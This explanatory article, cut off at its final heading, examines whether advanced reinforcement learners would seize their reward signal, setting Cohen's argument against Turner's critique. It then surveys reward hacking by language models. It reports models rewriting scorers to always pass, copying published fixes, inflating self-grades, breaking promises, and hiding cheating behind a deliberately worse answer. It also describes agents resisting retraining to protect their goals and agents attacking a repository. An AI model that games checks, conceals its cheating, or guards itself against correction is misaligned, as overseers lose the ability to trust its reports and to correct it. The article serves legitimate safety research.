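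The argument has a gap when an agent stops receiving reward and knows it. The agent still chooses the actions that would bring the most reward if reward were still arriving. If it holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, no reward comes back, so neither model makes a wrong prediction. Nothing it sees later can separate the models either, so the weight it gives each one stays where it was when the rewards stopped.

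According to Cohen, the rational thing for such an agent to do is to maximize the weighted average of the two models. If the proximal model has weight w, the agent tries to make

w × (number the camera sees) + (1 − w) × (number on the box)

as large as possible. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so neither goal can swamp the other, and an agent that is capable enough can nearly maximize both at once. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and spend vast resources protecting it. It would also spend vast resources on raising the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better.

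Suppose w is 0.1. An agent that wrecked the world to protect its camera would score at most 0.1, while one that protected the camera and kept the box near 1 would score nearly 1. An agent that has run the test and is 99 percent sure of the proximal model loses at most 0.01 by letting the box fall to 0. In the magic box story, then, the test removes most of the agent's reason to care about the world.

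Cohen excused the omission on what he called a technicality. He argued that people commonly treat the cost of something that does not exist as infinite, so an agent that cannot test already violates Assumption 4 as he first wrote it. This works logically. With an infinite cost, the formula gives the correct result that the agent does not test, and a case that violates an assumption cannot be a counterexample to an argument that depends on it.

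But this repair also makes the assumption harder to support, because it now requires people to go on sending rewards to their most advanced agents after deployment. Cohen argued that a brilliant agent would find a test that sacrifices little reward, but even a brilliant agent can't run one if it gets no reward to observe. Cohen expects people to keep sending rewards. He thinks continual learning will be extremely helpful to advanced agents, and critical in some settings, so he doubts that many developers would give it up without a good reason. The systems of the time gave this prediction mixed support. In the same podcast interview, Cohen noted that ChatGPT's users had no way to enter rewards during use, and that its developers must have supplied them during training. ChatGPT was not a long-term planner, but it shows that a very widely used product can do without rewards in deployment.

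An agent that cannot test the two explanations is not necessarily safe. It still takes over its reward signal, because it gives half its weight to the proximal explanation, under which doing so increases its reward. So the article's conclusion about tampering still holds, but its conclusion about catastrophe becomes doubtful. How people fare then depends on the distal explanation, and real designers have no infallible box to base it on.

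An agent might also become sure of the proximal model without any experiment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers an AI that never gets a chance to tamper with its reward during training, but may later reason about the possibility and reinterpret its past rewards as having come from the physical mechanism. The paper says this would take a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, since the AI would have to predict correctly that a kind of behaviour it had never tried would succeed. An agent that knew how engineers wire up a reward signal could predict the result of the paper test without running it. If it had done so before its rewards stopped, it would still put nearly all its weight on the proximal model, and cutting off its rewards would do little to protect people.

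## Does a trained agent aim at reward at all?

Cohen's argument assumes that a reinforcement learner chooses its actions to get reward. Some AI safety researchers reject that premise for agents whose behavior comes from training, and their objection bears on Assumption 1.

### What Assumption 1 requires

In his prize essay, Cohen writes that a sufficiently advanced agent "will do at least human-level hypothesis generation" about how its unknown environment works. His example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. He argues that it could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. On the same optimistic basis as his other figures, he gives a 10 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least 5 percent of very advanced agents.

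The argument needs the agent to form hypotheses about the source of its reward. Cohen derives this from a strict reading of his own assumption. How the environment works includes how it gives out reward, and the assumption is about what the agent will do, not what it could do. An agent that could work out where its reward comes from but never thought about it would therefore violate the assumption.

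One reader of the essay objected that nobody doubts an advanced agent can form hypotheses, and that the question is which goals drive it. Cohen admitted that his wording did not clearly signal the stronger reading, and said he regretted it. He made the point more directly on Hear This Idea, saying that above a certain level of competence an agent has to hypothesize well about the origin of "that which you're trying to maximize".

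Even this version assumes that the agent is trying to maximize reward, which is the disputed point. An agent could know exactly where its reward comes from and still not act to get it.

### Reward as a training signal

The fullest case for that possibility is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay that Alex Turner developed in conversations with fellow AI safety researcher Quintin Pope. Turner had believed the textbook view he attacks in the essay when he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If eating pizza normally brings the reward, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward.

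Turner's argument starts from what reward does inside a training algorithm. In policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, uses this rule:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction of adjustment that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and the learning rate is a small number that engineers choose.

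Suppose a robot's policy has a single parameter, θ, and the robot puts a piece of trash in the can with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50 percent at θ = 0. The robot happens to put the trash away, and a person presses a button that sends a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the rule raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to about 62 percent. A second success raises the probability to about 71 percent. The rewards made the robot more likely to put trash away, but the formula that determines its actions doesn't include reward.

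Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot becomes clever enough to learn that pressing the button triggers the update. Turner asks why it would press the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but training has strengthened the robot's tendency to deal with trash and not any interest in updates.

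He considers the reply that an agent early in training might think "if I put the trash away, I'll get reward", and that training would then strengthen that thought. He answers that an agent working in a blue room might equally think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue", yet nobody expects training to produce an agent that pursues blue walls.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) makes the same point from the agent's side. Sam Ringer writes that in the standard setup, a model takes a series of actions, a separate program scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model. If the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, black out, and wake again slightly altered, without ever seeing the reward. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, until eventually a dog sits on command although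 no dog ever got a biscuit. One reader replied that designers can also give the model its reward value as an input, which is a different setup. The 2022 article is about agents that do observe their reward, so Ringer's point does not directly apply to it.

Training does select for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that pursue it. He compares it to natural selection, which favored people who left many descendants but produced people who care about other things. He adds that training selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

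An agent that has acquired some other goal, such as putting away trash, would also have a reason to leave the button alone. If it foresees that pressing the button would make it care about the button, it can also foresee that it would put away less trash. The reader who questioned Assumption 1 made the same point with the example of a monk. The monk can foresee that a narcotic would feel more intensely rewarding than any meditation he has known, and that taking it would shift his goals towards the drug. He declines because he wants to keep his current goals, such as seeing other people smile.

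The monk meets Assumption 1 as Cohen worded it. He also meets the stronger reading, because he has correctly worked out where the reward would come from.

Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will end up maximizing reward. Turner's example is value iteration, a procedure that keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If taking a drug on the far side of the world carries a huge reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get the drug. But such guarantees depend on conditions like trying every option, and an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. Cohen would find that last step hard to dispute, since he and his colleagues proved something close to it about asymptotically optimal agents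 in 2020.

Turner grants that AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, would kill people and tamper with its reward forever, because its definition makes it a reward maximizer, but he denies that training pushes real systems towards AIXI. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a world-model. He thought the main lessons carried over to other methods, but that the choice of method would affect which goals emerge. He expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, as a secondary motive.

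So Turner disputes the 2022 argument only for agents whose way of choosing actions emerges from training, not for agents explicitly programmed to predict reward and pick the action with the highest prediction.

### Unfamiliar video games

Cohen's main reply is that an agent can succeed at some tasks only by forming hypotheses about where reward comes from, testing them, and acting on the result. Suppose an agent plays one video game fifty times, then moves on to another it has never seen, and so on. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game working out what raises the score, and the rest raising it. It can't rely on habits from training, because the next game may work differently.

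Cohen put the case to his critics on Twitter. They answered that such an agent would, like a person, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them for the game at hand. He responded that when reward measures success, asking where success comes from is the same as asking where reward comes from. He wrote in his essay that the critics had not replied. He also told readers not to treat the matter as reasonable academic disagreement. That advice seems premature.

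On Hear This Idea, Cohen suggested setting the word "reward" aside, as Turner had, though for a different purpose. The agent needs some observation that it treats as information about what to aim for. In a video game this is the score, which reaches the agent through something physical that the agent could interfere with. His example was a program that learns to play Mario by watching the score at the bottom of the screen. If the program were certain that the score is what it should maximize, he would expect it to try to interfere with its own view of the score.

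Ordinary training can produce a policy that learns from reward in this way. Meta-learning researchers, who train networks on many tasks so that the networks can themselves learn, illustrate this with a machine that has two levers, only one of which gives reward. A network without memory, trained with REINFORCE while the left lever gives reward, learns to pull left and keeps doing so if the levers are swapped after training stops. REINFORCE can also train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with a record of its own rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, although its parameters no longer change.

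A network that plays this game well has to do something equivalent to calculating the odds that the levers have swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent, and swaps are rare enough that the network starts at odds of 1 to 999 that one has just happened. Each failure multiplies those odds by 9. After three failures in a row the odds are about 0.7 to 1, and after four they are about 6.6 to 1, so the network should switch levers after the fourth.

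REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the policy it produced behaves as if it had one. Turner's restriction to model-free methods therefore rules out fewer counterexamples to his conclusion than it seems to. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

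Still, the two-lever machine gives the network no way to tamper, which limits what the example can prove. Suppose two students both study their exam marks to learn which topics they have misunderstood, one because she wants to understand the subject and the other to get high marks. They revise in the same way all year. If they are offered the password to the school's records, the student who wants to understand has no use for it, because she would learn nothing from a mark she typed in herself. Cohen's video-game argument shows that a capable general agent must learn from its reward as both students learn from their marks, but it doesn't show whether the agent aims at the reward itself or only uses it to learn about something else.

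Cohen addressed something like this in the discussion under his essay. A reader suggested that an agent might pursue a high score only because it likes games or is competitive. Cohen answered that the deeper motive doesn't matter. We can predict that Edward Snowden would probably go to jail if he tried to enter the White House, without knowing why he tried. Likewise, an agent that refines its idea of success by watching reward, and then pursues success, is optimizing reward whatever its reasons.

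This works as long as the motive never gives the agent a reason to stop. But an agent that wants to win games has a reason to stop before tampering with the score, because a fake score is not a win. The motives that Cohen leaves out therefore determine whether the agent tampers, which is what his argument is about, even though they make no difference to ordinary play.

He also argues in his essay that an agent that had found deliberate reward-seeking effective in unfamiliar settings would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find it effective there too. But Turner expects habits to stay attached to the situations in which training strengthened them. Neither offers evidence for his view of how far such a habit spreads, which is a question for experiments.

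### Dopamine, instincts and evolution

People are the only example either side has of generally intelligent agents that learn partly from reward. Most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward system. Turner takes this as support for his view, because he thinks people learn to care about things like dogs, and those values discourage wireheading. He also admits that the best evidence against his view is that some people do care strongly about the reward itself.

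Cohen thinks the comparison proves little, because people are not pure reinforcement learners and many of their drives are innate. He gives the example of sexual attraction, which many people remember feeling before anyone had touched them romantically, so it can't be a generalization from past rewards. He suspects that other instincts work directly against shortcuts to dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward. For instance, people who are already full find it disgusting and pointless to chew food and spit it out. If many human goals are innate, that would explain why people don't pursue the reward signal itself.

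Cohen went further and claimed that his critics held the opposite view, that the human brain starts out random and does only reinforcement learning. A reader objected that he had misread them. Turner and Pope's account of human values, shard theory, also assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning (learning by predicting its own inputs) and that genes wire a reward system into the brainstem and midbrain. The reader suggested that Cohen had missed this because he searched their posts for the words "innate" and "instinct", which do not appear.

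The reader is right about what shard theory includes, but a narrower difference remains. In shard theory, genes determine what triggers reward, and goals develop from that, while Cohen thinks genes specify some goals directly. If Cohen is right, humans are weaker evidence about trained agents than Turner supposes. But that would only take away some of the evidence for Turner's side, not add any for Cohen's.

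The comparison with evolution is harder for Cohen, but he answered it better. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he said that people do fairly well at leaving descendants but not amazingly, because evolution is a slow and crude optimizer and is still optimizing us. It can test a heuristic only through the number of offspring that real people with that heuristic have. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned world-model could simulate a world with sperm banks, find which policies do well there, and adjust the agent's policy before the agent encounters one.

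This bears on Turner's point about red objects. The goal and the red object appear together in the agent's real experience, but the algorithm can test policies on hypothetical cases where the two are separate, and keep only those that follow the reward.

To score an imagined scene in which the agent covers its camera, the algorithm has to get the reward from its learned world-model. The distal and proximal models fit the real record equally well but predict different rewards for this scene. Imagined practice will therefore teach the policy to cover the camera only if the world-model already gives more weight to the proximal model, either from its initial bias or because the agent has run the test with the paper.

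### What is verbal and what is not

Part of the disagreement is over what "reward" means. Turner uses the word for the number in the update rule. Cohen uses it for whatever the agent maximizes, so he would describe a chess program that "just wants to win" as maximizing reward and being certain that reward comes from winning. Turner would say that the program doesn't aim at reward. Both expect it to play chess and ignore the memory cell that records the result. Cohen concedes that, in one sense of the word, an agent that believes the distal model is not trying to optimize reward. He also agrees that earlier writers were wrong to assume that reinforcement learners would consider only proximal models. He thinks the critics have shown that an agent will probably consider the distal model, but have mistaken this for proof that it will consider only that model.

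That translation fits an agent that has never thought about the button, but not Turner's robot, which knows that the button produces the update and has no interest in it. In Cohen's vocabulary, an agent's beliefs about the source of its reward determine what it will pursue, so there is no way to describe an agent that accepts the proximal model and keeps putting trash away. The monk and the robot are both cases of this kind. Whether training produces such agents is a real disagreement that a change of vocabulary would not resolve.

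The two sides disagree less about whether an agent would interfere with the process that delivers reward. In a comment Turner quotes, Pope said that an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it would reject. He called this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. An agent that cares about trash has a reason to stop anyone from training it to care about something else, and so does an agent with almost any other goal.

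People do this too. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does, gives the examples of people addicted to alcohol who take disulfiram and people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone. He describes them as in effect editing their own reward functions to agree with what they already value. Everitt and colleagues count inappropriate influence on the reward process as tampering, so an agent that cut the wire from the button to protect its goals would seem to be tampering, even though it would lose reward.

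The 2022 abstract's conclusion that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of reward could therefore be true even if Turner is right about what agents want. But the agent would intervene for a different reason, to protect its goals from retraining. An agent that aims at reward has to keep the signal at its maximum until its horizon ends, whereas an agent that has secured its goals can ignore the signal and pursue them, which may be better or worse for people depending on what the goals are.

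### Reward-seeking as one possible outcome

More recent work tends to treat reward-seeking as one thing that training might produce, and examines what makes it more or less likely. Byrnes discusses a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, which would learn a world-model and a value function that estimates how good a plan is. The system would use the value function to choose a plan, and the reward function would score the plan only after it was carried out. Training pulls the value function towards the reward function, but the two can rate plans differently if the system has never tried them. Byrnes's example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The reward function would rate taking the drug highly, but the person avoids it because the value function rates it poorly.

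That is the monk's situation, but Byrnes does not find it reassuring. He says that if training shapes an AI's desires too little, they may settle on something its designers never meant, and if it shapes them too much, they fit the reward function so closely that the AI exploits every error in it. His example is an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings, and he counts wireheading as a special case of this problem. Stopping the shaping at some point might help, but he thinks simply switching off learning after a set time is too crude to work. On this picture, Turner and Cohen describe the results of different amounts of the same shaping.

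Byrnes also describes an ambiguity much like the one between the distal and proximal models. If a reward function depends only on outward behavior, a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. He argues that the AI will learn to avoid only getting caught, because rule-breaking that nobody notices goes unpunished and is often rewarded. In the magic box example, the evidence favored neither model, but here every undetected theft is evidence that only getting caught is bad. The AI can learn this without caring about the reward signal.

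*Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that we should take reward-seeking seriously as an outcome of training because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent that secretly cared about something else would have to work out each time that scoring well serves that other goal, while a reward-seeker would pursue the score directly. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the same two features also make a family of similar motivations plausible, which it calls fitness-seeking. The simplicity argument therefore raises the probability that an agent cares about something close to reward more than it raises the probability that the agent cares about reward itself.

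Variety in training may also matter. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad curriculum could strengthen thoughts about reward, since the same thought might help an agent solve mazes and write sonnets, while a maze-solving habit helps only with mazes. If a developer runs 10,000 training episodes spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can strengthen the maze habit in at most 100 episodes, but it can strengthen a habit of asking what earns reward in all 10,000.

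A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post that studies how reward-seeking emerges in toy models, says the post formalizes this intuition if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others. The commenter adds that an agent that reasons explicitly about reward may also improve faster, because it is more likely to find strategies that work, even if it is bad at them at first. But a habit of asking what the user wants is just as general as a habit of asking what earns reward, so variety alone can't favor one over the other. Which habit training favors would depend on how often what the user wants differs from what earns reward.

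Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent would learn to care about things like trash before it knew that reward existed, much as children come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. Developers now usually start reinforcement learning from a language model that has already read a great deal about reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has dropped his earlier argument, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimization spontaneously.

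### The observation that would decide it

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer can also be used as a test. An experimenter lets a trained agent choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, makes sure the agent understands the choice, and repeats the test in many settings. The possible agents differ as follows.

| Agent | Learns a new game from its score | Offered reward without the task | Given control of the reward signal |
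|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at reward | Yes | Accepts | Holds the signal at its maximum |
| Aims at the task and knows where reward comes from | Yes | Declines | Stops the signal from changing its goals, or ignores it |
| Acts on fixed habits | No | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

Cohen's video-game argument rules out only an agent with fixed habits. An agent that aims at reward and one that aims at the task behave alike until they can choose between reward and the task, so good performance can't show which aim an agent has.

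Turner has since proposed a stricter standard. The agent would have to choose getting reward without doing the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, after ordinary training and without being instructed or shown by example to maximize reward. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, because finding an unintended way to complete a task is a different failure.

Results short of that are hard to interpret, including those from experiments on language models. An agent that cares about the task might accept the reward if it expected the reward to help with the task later. An agent that cares about reward might refuse it if it suspected a trap and expected the operators to shut it down, as the agent with the paper might. An experimenter can deal with the first problem by offering reward that has no other use. The second problem is harder because the experimenter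 has to convince a suspicious agent that nobody will punish it for tampering, and a more capable agent has more reason to doubt that.

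## What language models have done with their own rewards

Since the 2022 article, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to train language models, and researchers have recorded how those models behave when they are being scored.

Much of this training involves repairing software. The model gets a program with a bug and earns reward if its fix passes hidden tests. A model games the reward if it finds and copies a fix that human programmers have already published, and tampers with the reward if it rewrites the tests so that any fix passes. According to the 2022 argument, an advanced agent would go further, taking control of whatever produces its reward and keeping that control when people try to take it back. Researchers have seen a lot of gaming and some tampering, but they have not reported a model taking lasting control in this way.

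Most researchers use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering, so many of their percentages mix the two. The models they test also usually get no reward during the test, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR treats cheating on its tests as evidence of what models learned in training, where scores did serve as rewards.

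### Copying the answer

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In one case, the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at a public set of programming problems. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of its successes. In another, Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research test it was taking and looked for the answers. It succeeded in two of these attempts and failed in sixteen.

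In both cases there was an answer to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models also search for an answer when there is none. Gui removed the later history from three large open-source projects, cut off the network, and set 20 repair tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Eight models, all from Chinese developers, tried each task three times. They could read files but not change them, so they could not tamper with a test. As Gui describes them, the instructions called the model a coding agent and did not explain the scoring.

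Nearly every model searched for the published fix anyway, first in the project's own records and sometimes across the rest of the machine. Models tended to search more on harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easier ones. Across ten of the tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine and Kimi K2.7 on one. Gui considers Kimi K2.7's search ordinary engineering, because the fault was in the build system and the model had to check what was installed.

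Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, also searched only on that task. Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the cheating reported in earlier Claude models, but Cursor's audit of the same model makes this doubtful. Opus 4.8 may copy an answer that is easy to find but not search for one that isn't there. The two studies also count cheating differently, since Gui treats browsing a project's history with routine commands as honest work.

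These searches are relevant to Assumption 1, which concerns how well an agent forms hypotheses. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the benchmark's builders might have left the real fix somewhere. The instructions had not suggested this hypothesis about where success comes from. Gui prefers a simpler explanation, that the models learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer and kept using it where it no longer worked. METR saw something similar in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which often wrote code to read the answers on one family of programming tasks, wrongly assuming they were available. A model with a good understanding of its environment would not have made that mistake so often.

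Language models can game a reward without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied frontier models in safety gridworlds, small artificial worlds like the one with diamonds and rocks, where the observed reward leaves out part of what the designers want. With no practice in these worlds, the models scored high on the observed reward and low on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. Some of their behavior looked safe only because they misunderstood the task.

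### Rewriting the scorer

The first well-known experiment on reward tampering by language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models on a series of tasks whose rewards could be gamed. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the program that computed their reward.

A year later METR found tampering in o3, a model that had gone through its developer's normal training. On HCAST, a collection of tasks covering many kinds of software work, METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research, the figure was over 30 percent, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring program. METR suggests that this made the program easier to bypass and also made the model more likely to think of doing so, though the RE-Bench tasks may simply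 be harder.

Some of this was gaming and some was tampering. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the program that judged its solutions with one that always returned a perfect score. On another task, it found and submitted the answer the scorer had already calculated, which is gaming, and interfered with the measurement of how long its work took, which is tampering. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

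METR then tried adding instructions to a task about speeding up AI training. It ran o3 20 times with each version and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
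| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, each run accounts for 5 percentage points, and chance alone would often move a result by 10, so the table shows no clear effect from any instruction. Telling o3 what people wanted made little difference, which suggests it already had this information. This is evidence against a large bias towards the distal model, the subject of Assumption 3, at least for o3 on this task.

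Training that rewards tampering can make it much more common. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model solved coding problems under a grader that would accept a test function the model wrote. A function that passed everything earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. Once the model discovered this during training, it reliably exploited it. With the same kind of prompt as in training, 49.8 percent of its responses combined a wrong solution with a test that could not fail. This figure excludes fake tests attached to correct solutions, so the model may have faked tests more often.

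Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran the most direct test, by letting models set their own reward. They begin with a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. An agent with a γ near 1 has a long horizon. Suppose also that one action, always available, gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always takes the first action collects

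1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that does honest work for one step and then does as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting this from the return for tampering gives tampering an advantage of at least 1 − r, which is at least 0.8 if honest work earns at most 0.2.

The result holds for every discount factor γ, including 0, so even a myopic agent would tamper. The 2022 argument needs a long horizon because its agent has to find out where its reward comes from and then win control of it. Africa and Ting assume that tampering carries no penalty and always works, and their experiment is set up the same way, so it doesn't test Assumptions 5 and 6, which concern whether an agent could take control against opposition.

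Researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarize news, judge whether film reviews were positive, and do single-digit arithmetic. In one condition, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward. In a third, the model's grade was its reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompt, so the model could learn whether its grade counted only from the rewards.

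When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, it earned close to the maximum, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside rewards. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. So these models overrated their own summaries even without control over the reward, and that control added about 0.37 to the gap. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right.

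The models were trained with REINFORCE, and each update strengthened their tendency to give high grades, so they did not have to guess that the grades they gave were their rewards. This fits Turner's account of reward as well as it fits Cohen's. It also makes Assumptions 1 to 4 barely relevant, since they are about an agent that investigates its reward.

Cohen and Turner also disagree about how far a habit of seeking reward spreads beyond the situations where training strengthened it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a relevant study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to make its products. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became drastically more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Misbehavior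 in general spread, which is not the same as a wish for reward spreading. Rogero also reports that the effect shrank when the developers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. This suggests that the spread depends partly on how the model interprets its cheating, not only on how much reward the cheating earned.

### Following the grader or the developer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish a model that aims at its reward from one that aims at what its developers want, although the two usually act alike. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores it in training, and observed whether its behavior changed to match.

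To do this, the researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents gave the grader and another party opposing preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one party preferred tended to infer that the others wanted the same. Following the grader could then have been a way of serving users.

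The models were saved copies of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In the main test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks its promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
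|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The figures in the last column were calculated for this reference. Odds of 87 to 13 are about 68 times odds of 9 to 91, so by late in the run the model's belief about the grader had come to have a very large effect on its behavior. The late copy's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents mainly made it keep its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern also held in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

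Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. For each of four copies of o3, they trained 36 versions with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law, which served as a control. The model's leanings changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

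They also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for accepted code. Both had learned to tamper by editing the test files. On one question of style, the average shift in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before that training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the tampering seems to have come with a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

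On the stronger reading of Assumption 1, the agent thinks about where its reward comes from. The late copy of o3 did, and its written reasoning often weighed what the grader would accept. Anthropic has looked for such thinking in its models' internal activity. In its account of Claude Opus 4.8, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished training environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Suppressing the model's representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

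The results are also relevant to Assumption 3, because a model with an overwhelming bias towards its developers' wishes would not have broken its promise so much more often after learning what the grader liked. But a grader's preferences lie somewhere between what developers want and the physical signal. A model can follow the grader without considering that its reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the experiment does not test whether the model considers this.

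The experiment also doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimizer, since the model was finishing a task and not collecting reward without one. Højmark and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Their evidence of a rise comes from one training run. The method also had trouble with one of the three models they built to check it. They had trained that model to please users, but it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

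### Finding out how the scorer works

Some recent models have worked to find out how people score them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero reads the report as showing that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, using elaborate methods to get the grading criteria.

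METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. Because of the cheating, METR could not settle on a measure of Sol's ability. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure. If METR counted it as success, the figure rose to more than 270 hours, beyond what METR considers reliable. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. In its own safety document for the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

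In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI repository Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded the next month that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

Sol's use of its submissions looks like a small case of the sensible experimenting we would expect under Assumption 2, since Sol gave up little and learned something that could raise its score. But it learned which answers would score well, not whether its real goal was the score or the work. A model that gets no reward during an evaluation can't run anything like the paper test, a gap Cohen noticed in Assumption 4.

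A model may also hold back because someone might check its work. Claude Mythos Preview obtained correct answers it was not supposed to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks", according to Anthropic's account, quoted by Højmark and colleagues. The risk of discovery might stop the agent with the paper, but here it only led the model to hide its cheating.

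### Control that lasts

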